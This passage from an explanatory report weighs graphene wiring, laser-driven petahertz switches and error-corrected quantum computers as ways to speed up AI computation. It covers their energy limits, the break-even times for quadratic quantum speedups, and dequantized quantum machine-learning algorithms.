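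The figures from Zhao and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how well a stack of graphene sheets would conduct. In their most conductive sample, a square of the sheet had a resistance of 125 ohms from one side to the other. Sheets in a stack lie about 0.34 nanometres apart. If every sheet conducted as well as this one, the stack would have about 2.5 times the resistance of a thick piece of copper with the same dimensions. It would conduct better than copper only in wires so thin that copper's resistivity was more than 2.5 times its value in thick pieces. This estimate favours graphene, because the sample owed its conductivity to a coating of oxygen that sheets inside a stack wouldn't have. Current also passes poorly from one sheet to the next, so the contacts would have to reach every sheet from the side. And manufacturers can't heat a chip much above 400 °C once its transistors are in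 place, which makes it hard to grow good graphene there.

Graphene also has competitors as a wiring material, such as niobium phosphide. The Stanford researchers made niobium phosphide ribbons 5 to 6 nanometres wide and 1.5 nanometres thick. The material carries much of its current along its surfaces and edges, so the ribbons conducted better as they got narrower. Better wires of either material would reduce delays within a chip, but would do little to shorten the time a GPU spends waiting for its memory and for other GPUs.

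### Switching with laser fields

Light's electric field reverses direction hundreds of trillions of times a second, so a laser pulse can push electrons far faster than a voltage on a wire can. Physicists call this lightwave electronics, and its natural unit is the petahertz, 10^15 cycles a second. Graphene is a popular material for it because graphene's electrons respond quickly and the material survives intense light.

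In 2022, researchers at the universities of Rochester and Erlangen used this effect to build a logic gate. They placed a strip of graphene between two gold electrodes and hit it with laser pulses only a few femtoseconds (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) long. The light produced two kinds of charge carriers. Real carriers jump to the upper band and keep moving after the pulse ends. Virtual carriers move only during the pulse, but can still push some charge into the gold. The direction of each current depends on the pulse's phase, the position of the wave's peaks within the pulse. The researchers used the phases of two pulses as the inputs. The output was 1 if the two resulting currents flowed the same way and added up, and 0 if they flowed in opposite directions and cancelled.

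The light sets off the current quickly enough to suggest that a gate like this could work at petahertz rates. But the instruments measured an average current over many identical pulses. The experiment did not perform 10^15 logic operations in a second, or even two in a row with the second depending on the first.

In 2025, a group at the University of Arizona sent laser pulses onto a graphene transistor in ordinary air. The light made electrons tunnel through a barrier, and the current switched between on and off within about 630 attoseconds (an attosecond is a thousandth of a femtosecond). The group reported a speed of 1.6 petahertz, which is one divided by 630 attoseconds. This figure describes how closely the current follows the light wave, not the rate at which the device accepted new data.

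The headlines of late 2026 came from an experiment that didn't involve a switch at all. Leong (2026), in *Graphene Discovery Could Unlock PC Chips 1,000x Faster Than Silicon*, reported on work led by the University of Regensburg, the study by Eggers and colleagues. They filmed how electrons in graphene respond to light:

1. A pulse of infrared light that oscillates 30 trillion times a second (30 terahertz) hits a sheet of graphene on silicon carbide. Its field pushes the electrons first one way and then the other.
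2. After a chosen delay, an ultraviolet pulse lasting less than 10 femtoseconds knocks some electrons out of the sheet.
3. A detector records their energies and directions, which reveal how the electrons were moving in the graphene at that moment.
4. Repeating this with different delays gives the frames of a film.

The film shows electrons jumping between graphene's two bands when the field drives them past the point where the bands touch. An electron that passes exactly through this point meets no gap and always crosses, while one that passes slightly to the side meets a small gap, which it can still jump if the field pushes it fast enough. *石墨烯中超快量子过程实现实时追踪* (张, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, puts the probability of a jump at up to 100%. idw's *A Quantum Elevator in Slow-Motion-Video* (2026), the universities' own announcement, says researchers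 have long suspected these jumps could become important in high-speed electronics.

An electron moved in this controlled way for an average of 9 femtoseconds before it scattered, mostly by setting off vibrations in the carbon sheet. In that time it travelled just under 10 nanometres. A computing device that depends on this motion would have to fit within about 10 nanometres and finish its work within about 9 femtoseconds.

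The infrared light oscillates 6,000 times for each tick of a 5 GHz processor clock, so comparing their frequencies easily produces factors in the thousands. The lasers, however, fired only 50,000 times a second. The table lists the main speeds in this section and what each measures.

| Device | Reported speed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan processor, molybdenum disulfide (2025) | 1 kilohertz | Clock rate |
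| Pennsylvania State computer, two-dimensional materials (2025) | 25 kilohertz | Clock rate |
| IBM z196, silicon (2010) | 5.2 GHz | Clock rate |
| Silicon-graphene-germanium transistor (2026) | 132 GHz | Cut-off frequency of one transistor |
| Los Angeles graphene transistor (2012) | 427 GHz | Cut-off frequency of one transistor |
| IBM silicon transistor (2007) | 485 GHz | Cut-off frequency of one transistor |
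| Regensburg film (2026) | 30 terahertz | Frequency of the light that moved the electrons |
| Arizona switch (2025) | 1.6 petahertz | One divided by the switching time of a current |

### What a light-driven computer would still need

A processor needs millions of gates that pass results to one another. The Rochester and Erlangen gate takes the phases of laser pulses as inputs and produces a small electric charge as output. A second gate can't use that charge as an input unless something first converts it into a laser pulse with the right phase. The gates in these experiments also fail two of Miller's conditions, because they don't drive other gates or clean up the signal.

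The gates would also have to sit close together. At 10^15 steps a second, a step lasts one femtosecond, and light travels 300 nanometres in that time. With transistors 50 nanometres apart, as on the imec wafer, a signal could pass at most six of them before the next step began. Ordinary wires and all existing memory would be far too slow. A processor could do a few steps at this rate among neighbouring gates, but it would then have to wait thousands of steps for data from across the chip.

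Heat is probably the hardest limit. Suppose a switch uses only 1 attojoule each time, a tenth of McMahon's upper figure for a modern transistor. At 10^15 operations a second:

10⁻¹⁸ joules × 10^15 per second = 0.001 watts per switch

A billion switches would give off a megawatt of heat, over 1,400 times as much as an H100. If they covered 8 square centimetres, about the area of a large GPU, each square centimetre would have to give off 125 kilowatts, roughly 20 times what the same area of the Sun's surface radiates. At 5 GHz, the same billion switches would give off 5 watts.

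A budget of one attojoule is very little for a switch that runs on light, since a single photon at 10^15 hertz carries 0.66 attojoules. Today's experiments use far more. Each of the two laser amplifiers in Regensburg produces pulses of 1.5 millijoules, though only a small part of that energy reaches the graphene.

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 0.003 attojoules of heat. No practical device comes near this limit, but even at the limit, a billion switches that each erased a bit 10^15 times a second would give off about 3 kilowatts. Reversible circuits, which avoid erasing bits, could in theory use less energy, but they usually save it by switching slowly.

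With a fixed power supply, the total number of switching operations per second depends on the energy of each operation, whatever the clock speed. At 1 attojoule per operation, 700 watts can power 7 × 10^20 operations a second. That is enough for 140 billion switches at 5 GHz or 700,000 switches at a petahertz. Both machines would have the same throughput. The petahertz machine would have much higher serial speed, but its 700,000 switches would be enough for only about 35 of the 16-bit multipliers described earlier, with none left to store a model's weights.

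## Why quantum computers take fewer steps but slower ones

Graphene transistors and laser-driven switches are attempts to shorten each step of a calculation. Each step on a quantum computer takes far longer than a transistor needs to switch, and *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a US workshop, says the elementary operations of current quantum technology are unlikely to get faster. Any advantage therefore has to come from needing far fewer steps.

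### Amplitudes, measurement and interference

A qubit is a physical system with two states, labeled 0 and 1, such as a tiny superconducting circuit or a single ion (a charged atom). Each state has a number called an amplitude, and if neither amplitude is zero, the qubit is in a superposition. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, with a probability equal to the square of that state's amplitude. For example, a qubit with amplitudes of 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1 gives 0 in 36% of cases and 1 in 64%. The measurement destroys the superposition, and nobody can read the amplitudes directly.

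Two qubits have four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and every extra qubit doubles the number, so twenty qubits have about a million. A quantum computer can apply a test to all of these combinations in one operation, which is why people often say that it tries every answer at once. But a measurement returns only one answer. If one of a million answers passes the test and all of them have the same amplitude, 1/1,000, the measurement picks an answer at random and has a one in a million chance of finding the right one, the same as a blind guess.

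To do better, a quantum algorithm needs interference, which is possible because amplitudes can be negative. The Hadamard gate, a common operation, turns 0 into a superposition with amplitudes of about 0.71 for both 0 and 1. It turns 1 into a superposition with about 0.71 for 0 and −0.71 for 1. Applying the gate once to a qubit in state 0 and then measuring it gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Applying the gate twice before measuring always gives 0. Two routes lead to each result, and the amplitude of a route is the product of the amplitudes of its steps. The routes to 0 have amplitudes of 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1. The routes to 1 have amplitudes of 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel.

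### Grover's search on four items

In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover found a way to use interference for searching. Suppose that two qubits represent four items and a test circuit can recognise the one we want, which is the third.

1. A Hadamard gate on each qubit gives all four items an amplitude of 1/2. A measurement now would find the third item one time in four.
2. The test circuit flips the sign of the third item's amplitude, so the four amplitudes are 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 and 1/2. Their squares haven't changed, so a measurement would still find it only one time in four.
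3. Another circuit reflects every amplitude about the average, which is 1/4. An amplitude a becomes 2 × 1/4 − a, so 1/2 becomes 0 and −1/2 becomes 1.
4. A measurement now gives the third item with certainty.

The quantum computer ran the test once, while an ordinary computer would need 2.25 tests on average. The operator has to know when to stop, because repeating steps 2 and 3 would return the amplitudes to a size of 1/2 and the chance of success to one in four.

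With a million items, the right one starts with an amplitude of 1/1,000, and each of the early rounds adds about 2/1,000. After 100 rounds the chance of success is about 4%, compared with 0.01% for 100 ordinary look-ups. After 785 rounds it is close to 100%. The rounds must run one after another, and Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can search an unstructured list in substantially fewer rounds.

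### Quadratic and exponential speedups

Grover's algorithm gives a quadratic speedup. For some other problems, the number of steps grows exponentially with the problem's size, n, on an ordinary computer, but only as a fixed power of n, such as n³, on a quantum computer. The table compares how these speedups change when the problem doubles in size.

| Size n | Ordinary computer (2ⁿ steps) | Quadratic speedup | Quartic speedup | Exponential speedup (n³ steps) |
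|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10^18 | 10^9 | 33,000 | 216,000 |
| 120 | 10^36 | 10^18 | 10^9 | 1.7 million |

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, sort the main applications by type of speedup. Exponential speedups exist for simulating molecules and materials, which are themselves quantum systems, and for finding the prime factors of large numbers. Peter Shor's algorithm for factoring would break widely used encryption. Exponential speedups also exist for certain systems of linear equations, but loading the data can cancel the gain. Quadratic speedups apply to far more tasks, including searching, many optimization problems and Monte Carlo methods, which estimate an average from random samples. A few problems fall in between. For example, Matthew Hastings found a quartic speedup for tensor principal component analysis, the task of finding a hidden pattern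 in a noisy array of numbers.

Most of the exponential speedups are measured against the best known methods for ordinary computers. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) still treats Shor's algorithm as strong evidence of a quantum advantage, because people have gone so long without finding a fast ordinary method for factoring. It also gives an example from physics, in which a quantum computer can efficiently cool a quantum system to a local minimum, a state whose energy no small change can lower. If a widely believed conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can't do this efficiently. Finding the system's lowest-energy state is probably hard even for a quantum computer.

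### How error correction works

Qubits are fragile. According to Quantinuum's *Helios NGStack* (2026), operations on two physical qubits go wrong about 8 times in 10,000 on Helios, the company's 98-ion computer. A calculation with a billion operations would fail at that rate.

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. An unknown qubit state can't be copied, and measuring it destroys the superposition. Engineers therefore spread one qubit's amplitudes over three qubits, so that the amplitude for 0 belongs to 000 and the amplitude for 1 belongs to 111. They use extra qubits to check whether the first and second match and whether the second and third match. If the second one flips, both checks show a mismatch, which identifies the faulty qubit without revealing whether the group stands for 0 or 1. Full codes have another set of checks for errors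 that flip the sign of an amplitude.

The protected group is a logical qubit. Its strength depends on the code distance d, and a code with an odd distance can correct (d − 1)/2 errors at a time. More qubits also mean more things that can fail, so a larger code only helps if the physical error rate p is below a threshold, p_th. In that case the logical error rate falls roughly in proportion to

(p/p_th)^((d + 1)/2)

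*Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Helios by storing a logical qubit through 20 rounds of checks. With 13 ions (distance 3), there were about 550 logical errors per million rounds. With 37 ions (distance 5) there were 38, and with 73 ions (distance 7) there were 5. Each step up in distance cut the error rate by a factor of about 12. The last figure comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be 3 or 9 per million.

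### Why logical operations are slow

The checks can go wrong, so the machine has to repeat them to get a reliable result. On a flat chip, engineers usually make two logical qubits interact by lattice surgery, in which they merge the two patches of physical qubits, keep them merged for d rounds of checks, and split them again. Here d is the code distance, so an interaction at distance 30 takes 30 rounds. *Design automation and space-time reduction for surface-code logical operations* (2026) uses these d rounds as its basic unit of time.

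Some operations take even longer. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any quantum circuit made only of Clifford gates, which include the Hadamard gate, so a useful algorithm needs other gates too. Most error-correcting codes can't perform these other gates directly. The machine first has to prepare "magic states" in separate qubits and purify them by combining several imperfect ones. It then uses them up as it performs the gates.

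A common example is the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. It does the work of an AND gate, so the test circuit in a realistic Grover search needs a lot of them. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, estimate that one Toffoli gate takes 5.5 × d rounds of checks. With superconducting qubits, a distance of 30 and 1 microsecond per round:

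5.5 × 30 × 1 microsecond ≈ 170 microseconds

The assumed round time is realistic, since Google measured 1.1 microseconds on its Willow chip. An ordinary chip does the same logic operation with a few transistors in well under a nanosecond. The gap is about ten orders of magnitude if the comparison also counts the hardware each machine uses for the operation.

Trapped ions are more accurate but slower. Helios moves its ions to where lasers act on them, and each batch of up to 16 needs about 2 milliseconds of cooling first. Babbush and colleagues assumed an "ambitious but attainable" 0.1 milliseconds per round for ions, which gives 17 milliseconds per Toffoli gate. Helios is much slower than that. Lavasani and colleagues report that their fastest decoders, the programs that interpret the checks, take 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds per round, about a tenth as long as the round itself.

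Neutral-atom machines hold uncharged atoms in focused laser beams. Designers commonly assume about 1 millisecond per round, most of it for moving and measuring the atoms. With the same recipe, a Toffoli gate would take 165 milliseconds. But the machine can move its atoms, so it can lay one logical qubit over another and let all their atoms interact in pairs. This may need only about one round instead of d. If that made the whole Toffoli gate 30 times faster, it would take 5.5 milliseconds.

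Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, ran standard test circuits on several machines. They counted each rotation of a single qubit as one operation and each gate between two qubits as two. They measured 4.9 operations a second on Helios with small logical qubits, after a deduction for errors.

| Device | What the time measures | Time |
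|---|---|---|
| Transistor | One switch | about 1 picosecond |
| Processor at 5 GHz | One clock step | 0.2 nanoseconds |
| Superconducting qubits | One logical Toffoli gate (estimate) | 170 microseconds |
| Fast human neuron | Interval between spikes at its peak rate | 2.2 milliseconds |
| Trapped ions | One logical Toffoli gate (estimate) | 17 milliseconds |
| Neutral atoms | One logical Toffoli gate (estimate) | 5.5–165 milliseconds |
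| Helios, logical qubits | Average time per benchmark operation (measured) | about 200 milliseconds |

By this measure, a superconducting quantum computer would be about 13 times faster than a neuron and 850,000 times slower than an ordinary processor. An ion-based machine would be slower than a neuron.

### The break-even time

How many steps must a quantum computer save to make up for this? Take a problem with a quadratic speedup. The quantum computer evaluates a test M times, one after another, and each evaluation takes a time t_q. An ordinary processor needs M² evaluations of t_c each, and P processors can share them. The two running times are:

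quantum time = M × t_q

ordinary time = M² × t_c / P

The quantum computer wins if its time is shorter, which means that M has to be larger than P × t_q/t_c. Multiplying this smallest M by t_q gives the break-even time:

T = P × t_q² / t_c

If the job takes the quantum computer less than the break-even time, the ordinary processors would have finished it sooner. The break-even time grows with the square of the time each quantum evaluation takes, so making each evaluation ten times slower raises it a hundredfold.

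Suppose that t_q is 10 milliseconds and t_c is 1 microsecond. Both values favor the quantum computer, because 10 milliseconds allows only 59 superconducting Toffoli gates, while 1 microsecond allows an ordinary processor 5,000 clock steps. For a speedup of degree k, in which ordinary processors need M^k evaluations, the same reasoning gives T = t_q × (P × t_q/t_c)^(1/(k − 1)).

| Ordinary processors | Quadratic (k = 2) | Cubic (k = 3) | Quartic (k = 4) |
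|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 seconds | 1 second | 0.2 seconds |
| 10,000 | 11.6 days | 100 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 1 million | about 3 years | 17 minutes | 22 seconds |

A quadratic speedup that looks useful compared with one conventional processor looks nearly useless compared with a million working in parallel. AI companies run far more than a million processors, and many tasks with quadratic speedups are easy to divide among them.

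Babbush and colleagues at Google applied this method to two examples. The simpler is a test with only 100 Toffoli gates, which takes a quantum computer 17 milliseconds and an ordinary processor 33 nanoseconds. The break-even time is 2.4 hours against one processor, 100 days against a thousand and 280 years against a million.

Their more realistic example is simulated annealing, which looks for a good solution by making random changes and accepting fewer and fewer bad ones. They applied it to a problem with 512 items, similar to the Ising problems that PACE solves with light. One step takes 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on an ordinary processor, so the quantum computer would need 320 days to catch up with one processor and 880,000 years to catch up with a million. Most problems of this size take far less work than that, so ordinary computers would solve them first.

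Hoefler and colleagues asked how complicated each evaluation could be if a quantum computer had to beat one purpose-built ordinary chip within about two weeks. Their hypothetical machine has 10,000 logical qubits and takes only 10 microseconds per logical operation. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes it 200 operations in a row, or 2 milliseconds. It has room for 21 multipliers, so it does about 10,500 multiplications a second, compared with 195 trillion for an A100 GPU.

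With a quadratic speedup, each evaluation could contain at most 68 elementary logical operations, a fifth of what one 16-bit multiplication needs. Hardly any useful evaluation is that simple. A cubic speedup would allow 45,800 multiplications and a quartic one 2.8 million. Both groups conclude that quadratic speedups are not enough for the first generations of error-corrected machines and that researchers should look for larger speedups.

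### Replies to the break-even argument

Faster error correction would greatly shorten the break-even time, which depends on the square of t_q. Babbush and colleagues recalculated the annealing example against a thousand processors and found a break-even time of 880 years at today's estimated gate speed. This falls to 8.8 years if Toffoli gates are 10 times faster, 32 days if they are 100 times faster, and 7.7 hours if they are 1,000 times faster. They thought a factor of 1,000 would probably take a major breakthrough, partly because each layer of non-Clifford gates has to wait for a measurement.

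Better circuits can help too. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021) studies a calculation that banks use to price the risk that a trading partner defaults. Its more efficient circuits make its estimate less pessimistic than that of Babbush and colleagues, but it reaches the same conclusion about quadratic speedups on modest machines.

A company could also use many quantum computers at once. If 100 of them each search a hundredth of a list, each needs a tenth as many rounds, so the search finishes only 10 times sooner. Against P ordinary processors, Q quantum computers have a break-even time of (P/Q) × t_q²/t_c. A million quantum computers would therefore cut the break-even time in the table from 3 years back to 100 seconds, but each would need its own logical qubits and error correction.

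The argument is weaker for tasks that ordinary processors can't share. If every evaluation depends on the one before, P is effectively 1, however many processors the company owns. Babbush and colleagues accept that a quadratic speedup would be more promising on such a task, but they expect most known examples to be easy to split up.

Slow steps do little to cancel an exponential speedup. Chemists want to calculate the energy of FeMoco, the cluster of iron and molybdenum that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Proctor and colleagues estimate that this requires 1,459 logical qubits and about a billion Toffoli gates. A billion gates take two days at 170 microseconds each and 197 days at 17 milliseconds each, which is slow but still possible for a calculation that ordinary computers can't do. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives an estimate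 of 23.6 hours for a version of the problem on 6,808 cat qubits, which are superconducting qubits designed to suppress one kind of error.

### Quantum computers in late 2026

No machine can run anything close to a billion Toffoli gates yet. Proctor and colleagues measured the largest test circuits that leading computers can complete with acceptable accuracy, along with their speed.

| Machine | Qubits used | Operations completed | Operations per second |
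|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow (superconducting) | 6 | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston (superconducting) | 6 | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum Helios (ions) | 16 | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios with error correction | 4 logical | 40 | 4.9 |

Error correction made Helios worse on this test because the overhead of the small, simple code outweighed its benefits. To calculate FeMoco's energy or factor a 2,048-bit encryption key, a machine would have to complete the equivalent of 250 to 340 million operations, roughly 200,000 times the best result in the table. Speed is a smaller problem, because the superconducting machines, using unprotected qubits, already exceed the rates needed to finish in five days, which are about 800 operations a second for FeMoco and 5,700 for the key.

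The number of logical qubits is a poor guide to progress, because some are much better protected from errors than others. The Quantum Insider's *Illuminating Helios* (2025) reports 94 logical qubits made from the machine's 98 physical ones, or 48 with full error correction. Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, describes 30 logical qubits in 80 neutral atoms. Their code has a distance of 2, so it can detect an error but not locate it. Researchers usually discard the affected runs, but this doesn't work for long calculations because nearly every run contains an error.

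Error rates are improving quickly. In an October 2026 press release, Quantinuum describes its record as 5 errors per million operations, but in the paper by Lavasani and colleagues, that figure is for rounds of storage. Logical gates had about 70 errors per million, at the smaller code distance of 5, and the team did the decoding after the experiment. They have yet to show that larger codes also give better magic states.

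In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) tested a code that fits two logical qubits into 20 ions, plus extra ions for the checks. Many of its logical gates need only operations on single ions and a change of labels in the software, so they take little time. The code had about 46 errors per million rounds for each logical qubit. Berthusen and colleagues expect the first useful applications to need error rates between 1 per million gates and 1 per 100 million.

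Superconducting chips are much faster but further from these error rates. On Google's Willow chip in 2024, each step up in code distance roughly halved the logical error rate, compared with the factor of 12 on Helios. If both trends continued, reaching one error per 10 billion rounds would take about 430 ions or about 5,200 superconducting qubits per logical qubit. Operations between logical qubits on superconducting chips are also at an early stage. *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (2026) demonstrates them for two logical qubits of distance 3, without real-time error correction. *Teleportation of Logical Qubits using Lattice Surgery with Superconducting Circuits* (2026) reports moving a state from one such qubit to another, and finds that repeating the checks after the merge reduces logical errors.

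Quantum computers have already beaten ordinary ones at some tasks, mostly tasks chosen for the purpose. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) describes the best-known experiments, which sample from the output of random circuits, as a weak advantage that nobody can verify at the sizes where ordinary computers fail. It forecasts that early practical uses will need a million to a billion operations, and broad uses in chemistry, cryptography and optimization a billion to a trillion. Ordinary methods sometimes catch up. One quantum simulation of a magnetic material beat brute-force calculation, but according to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms*, cleverer ordinary programs later reproduced its results.

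Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran algorithms for optimization and linear equations on up to 12 logical qubits, but did not show that the whole calculation was protected from errors. It also reports that Google won 98.3% of rounds in a task where the classical limit is 88.9%, which is a real quantum advantage in how often the machine succeeds, not in how fast it works.

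*A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026), a story on the news site GCN, reports that a machine with 70 error-corrected logical qubits finished a task in autumn 2026 that would have taken ordinary data centres years. No supercomputer could check the answer in a reasonable time, so confidence in it depends on the error correction. A news story is weaker evidence than the builders' own measurements, and speed on one task is little evidence of speed on others.

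Companies promise much larger machines soon. Quantinuum aims for fault-tolerant computing, in which errors don't build up however long the calculation runs, by 2029. IBM announced in 2025 that it would build a machine by 2029 with 200 logical qubits, able to run 100 million operations. That is about a seventh of the logical qubits and a tenth of the operations that the FeMoco calculation needs. Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker* follows 50 milestones at 21 companies and lists 27 as delivered, 21 as announced and only 2 as late, though it relies on the companies' own reports for some of the deliveries. Proctor and colleagues are more cautious, estimating that at the pace of improvement since 2018, unprotected qubits wouldn't reach the scale of FeMoco until 2050 to 2070, even if their error rates allowed it. Reaching it in the early 2030s, as some roadmaps project, would take progress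 four times as fast.

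## Whether quantum algorithms can speed up machine learning

An exponential speedup can make up for slow logical gates, so quantum computers would help AI most if the arithmetic of neural networks allowed one. The state of 33 qubits has 8.6 billion amplitudes, more than the number of weights in Llama 3.1 8B, and one quantum operation can change all of them together. But most proposals run into trouble either putting the right numbers into the amplitudes or getting a useful answer out afterwards.

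### Solving equations with HHL

In 2008 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd invented a quantum algorithm, now known as HHL, for solving systems of linear equations. Such a system has the form Ax = b, where A is a known n-by-n grid of numbers, b is a known list and x is the list to find. Many machine-learning methods, such as fitting a formula to data, work by solving such a system.

Take a tiny case in which A doubles the first number in a list and quadruples the second, and b is (6, 4). The solution is x = (3, 1). A quantum computer running HHL would go through these steps:

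1. It loads b into its amplitudes. Their squares have to add up to 1, so (6, 4) becomes about (0.83, 0.55).
2. It applies an operation built from A that turns the phase of each amplitude at a rate set by its stretch factor. Interference converts these rates into the numbers 2 and 4, stored in extra qubits.
3. It shrinks each amplitude in proportion to its stretch factor. This can fail, and a check on another qubit shows whether the computer has to start again.
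4. It clears the extra qubits. The amplitudes are now about (0.95, 0.32), in the same 3-to-1 proportion as the solution.

The running time is roughly proportional to log(n) × κs/ε, where s is the number of nonzero entries in each row of A, ε is the allowed error, and κ is the ratio of the largest stretch factor to the smallest, which is 2 in the example. An ordinary computer needs n² steps just to read every entry of A.

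However, the user never sees the numbers 0.95 and 0.32. A measurement returns "first" nine times in ten and "second" one time in ten. Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, an essay that *Nature Physics* published as *Read the fine print* (2015), lists four conditions for keeping the exponential speedup:

- The computer can load b quickly.
- It can apply A quickly, for instance because each row has only a few nonzero entries.
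- κ is small.
- The user needs only a summary of x, such as the positions of any very large entries. Learning one particular entry generally takes about n repetitions.

The loading condition is hard to meet when the data are a long list of ordinary numbers. Theorists often assume a quantum memory, or QRAM, that lets the computer read all its entries at once in superposition. Nobody has built a large one. Aaronson says the memory must also be passive, with no processor at each cell. If each cell had a processor, those processors could solve the equations in about (log n)² steps without a quantum computer.

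Without QRAM, the computer has to load the numbers one at a time. At one Toffoli gate per number and 170 microseconds per gate, loading the 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B would take 16 days, and the next measurement would destroy the loaded state. A forward pass multiplies by matrices instead of solving equations as HHL does, but on a quantum computer it would have the same problems with loading and reading data, so HHL offers no obvious way to produce tokens faster.

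HHL gives exponential speedups for some equations. Its inventors showed that any quantum algorithm, including Shor's, can be written as a linear system, although Aaronson calls these systems extremely artificial. A more natural candidate is calculating how radio waves scatter off a smooth object. A formula supplies the entries of A and b, so the computer doesn't have to load a long list, and an engineer may want only one or two numbers from the solution. But even for this problem, nobody had ruled out an equally fast method on an ordinary computer.

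### Tang's classical equivalent

The best candidate for a practical exponential speedup in machine learning used to be a recommendation algorithm that Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published in 2016. It works on a table of users and products, and assumes that a small number of patterns, k, explain most people's tastes. According to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024), its running time depends on k and the logarithm of the table's size, while the running time of the best ordinary algorithms at the time grew in proportion to the table's size.

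In 2018 Ewin Tang, an undergraduate working with Aaronson, found an algorithm for ordinary computers whose running time also grows only with the logarithm of the table's size. Kerenidis and Prakash had stored the table in a tree that holds sums of squares, so that a quantum computer could load it quickly. If a user's scores for two products are 3 and 1, the tree holds 9, 1 and their total, 10. Tang noticed that an ordinary computer can use the same tree to pick the first product 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, just as a measurement of the quantum state would. Tang's algorithm samples some rows and columns this way, finds patterns in the much smaller table they form, and uses those patterns to pick a recommendation.

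The exponential speedup had therefore come from how the data were stored. Tang's *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling* (2019) adds that preparing the input can take so long that a quantum algorithm ends up as slow as an ordinary one. *Sampling-based sublinear low-rank matrix arithmetic framework for dequantizing quantum machine learning* (2019) lists ordinary equivalents for several other quantum algorithms, including ones for clustering data and for finding the main directions in which data vary.

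These equivalents can still be much slower than the quantum versions, at least in theory. For fitting a formula to data, *An Improved Classical Singular Value Transformation for Quantum Machine Learning* (2023) gives running times proportional to κF × log(1/ε) for the quantum algorithm and κ¹¹F⁴/ε² for the ordinary one, where F measures the overall size of the numbers in the table. If κ and F are both 10 and ε is 0.1, the formulas give about 230 and 10¹⁷, leaving out constant factors.

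Such formulas describe the worst case. *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice* (2019) tested earlier versions on share prices and film ratings and found that they can run much faster than their proven limits suggest.

Tang's method also needs a table that can be closely approximated by a few patterns. It doesn't cover all the equations that HHL can solve, and *Quantum Deep Learning* (2026) also describes "principled limits" to the search for ordinary equivalents of quantum algorithms. Quantum speedups remain only for particular problems with suitable data, so a faster recommendation algorithm would not make a language model write faster.

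### Training a network as one system of equations

HHL might still help with training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. In 2024 Junyu Liu and colleagues proposed using it to solve for many adjustments at once. HHL needs linear equations, but each adjustment depends nonlinearly on the current weights, so they treat every product of weights as a new unknown. With d weights and products of up to three weights, each training step has d + d² + d³ unknowns. This would be impractical on an ordinary computer for large d, but HHL's running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of unknowns.

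*A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates when quantum-enhanced training would become faster than classical training, assuming 100 training steps and a result with only 100 nonzero weights.

| What the comparison includes | Weights at break-even | Time at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the enlarged equations | about 1,000 | about 10^9 seconds (32 years) |
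| The same, with loading and reading out | about 1 million | about 10^19 seconds (300 billion years) |
| The whole process against standard training | about 10^21 | over 10^20 seconds (3 trillion years) |

Reading out the answer accounts for most of the jump between the first two rows. Each measurement destroys the state, so the algorithm must be run again for the next one, and recovering 100 weights to within 1% takes about 10 billion runs. The third row uses standard training as the ordinary computer's method, because nobody would train a network by solving the enlarged equations on an ordinary machine. The break-even size is then a billion times that of a trillion-weight model.

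Some of the assumptions strongly favour the quantum computer. Its logical gates take 10 nanoseconds, less than a hundredth of the time Google's Willow takes for one round of error checks, while the ordinary processor does a billion operations a second, a millionth of what an H100 can do. Others work against it. Wolf and colleagues used a version of the solver whose running time grows with κ²/ε², because it was the only one with a detailed hardware estimate. The version that Liu's group had in mind grows with κ × log(1/ε). With κ at 202 and ε at 0.01, that version would be about 400,000 times faster if the constant factors are similar, which would cut the running time from three trillion years to about 7 million.

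A faster solver also wouldn't remove the work of setting up the equations. Setup requires one calculation of the gradient, which measures how each weight affects the error, while 100 steps of standard training require 100 such calculations. Even an instantaneous solver would therefore make training at most about 100 times faster. That would still be a huge gain, but it would require unusually stable training steps and almost all the final weights to be zero. The trained model would run on ordinary chips at the usual speed.

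### Trainable circuits and barren plateaus

Other researchers give up on guaranteed speedups and train a quantum circuit as if it were a neural network. Some of the circuit's gates rotate qubits by adjustable angles, which act as its weights. The quantum computer runs the circuit many times, and an ordinary computer averages the measurements, calculates the error, and changes the angles to reduce it. Small circuits like this run on today's machines without error correction.

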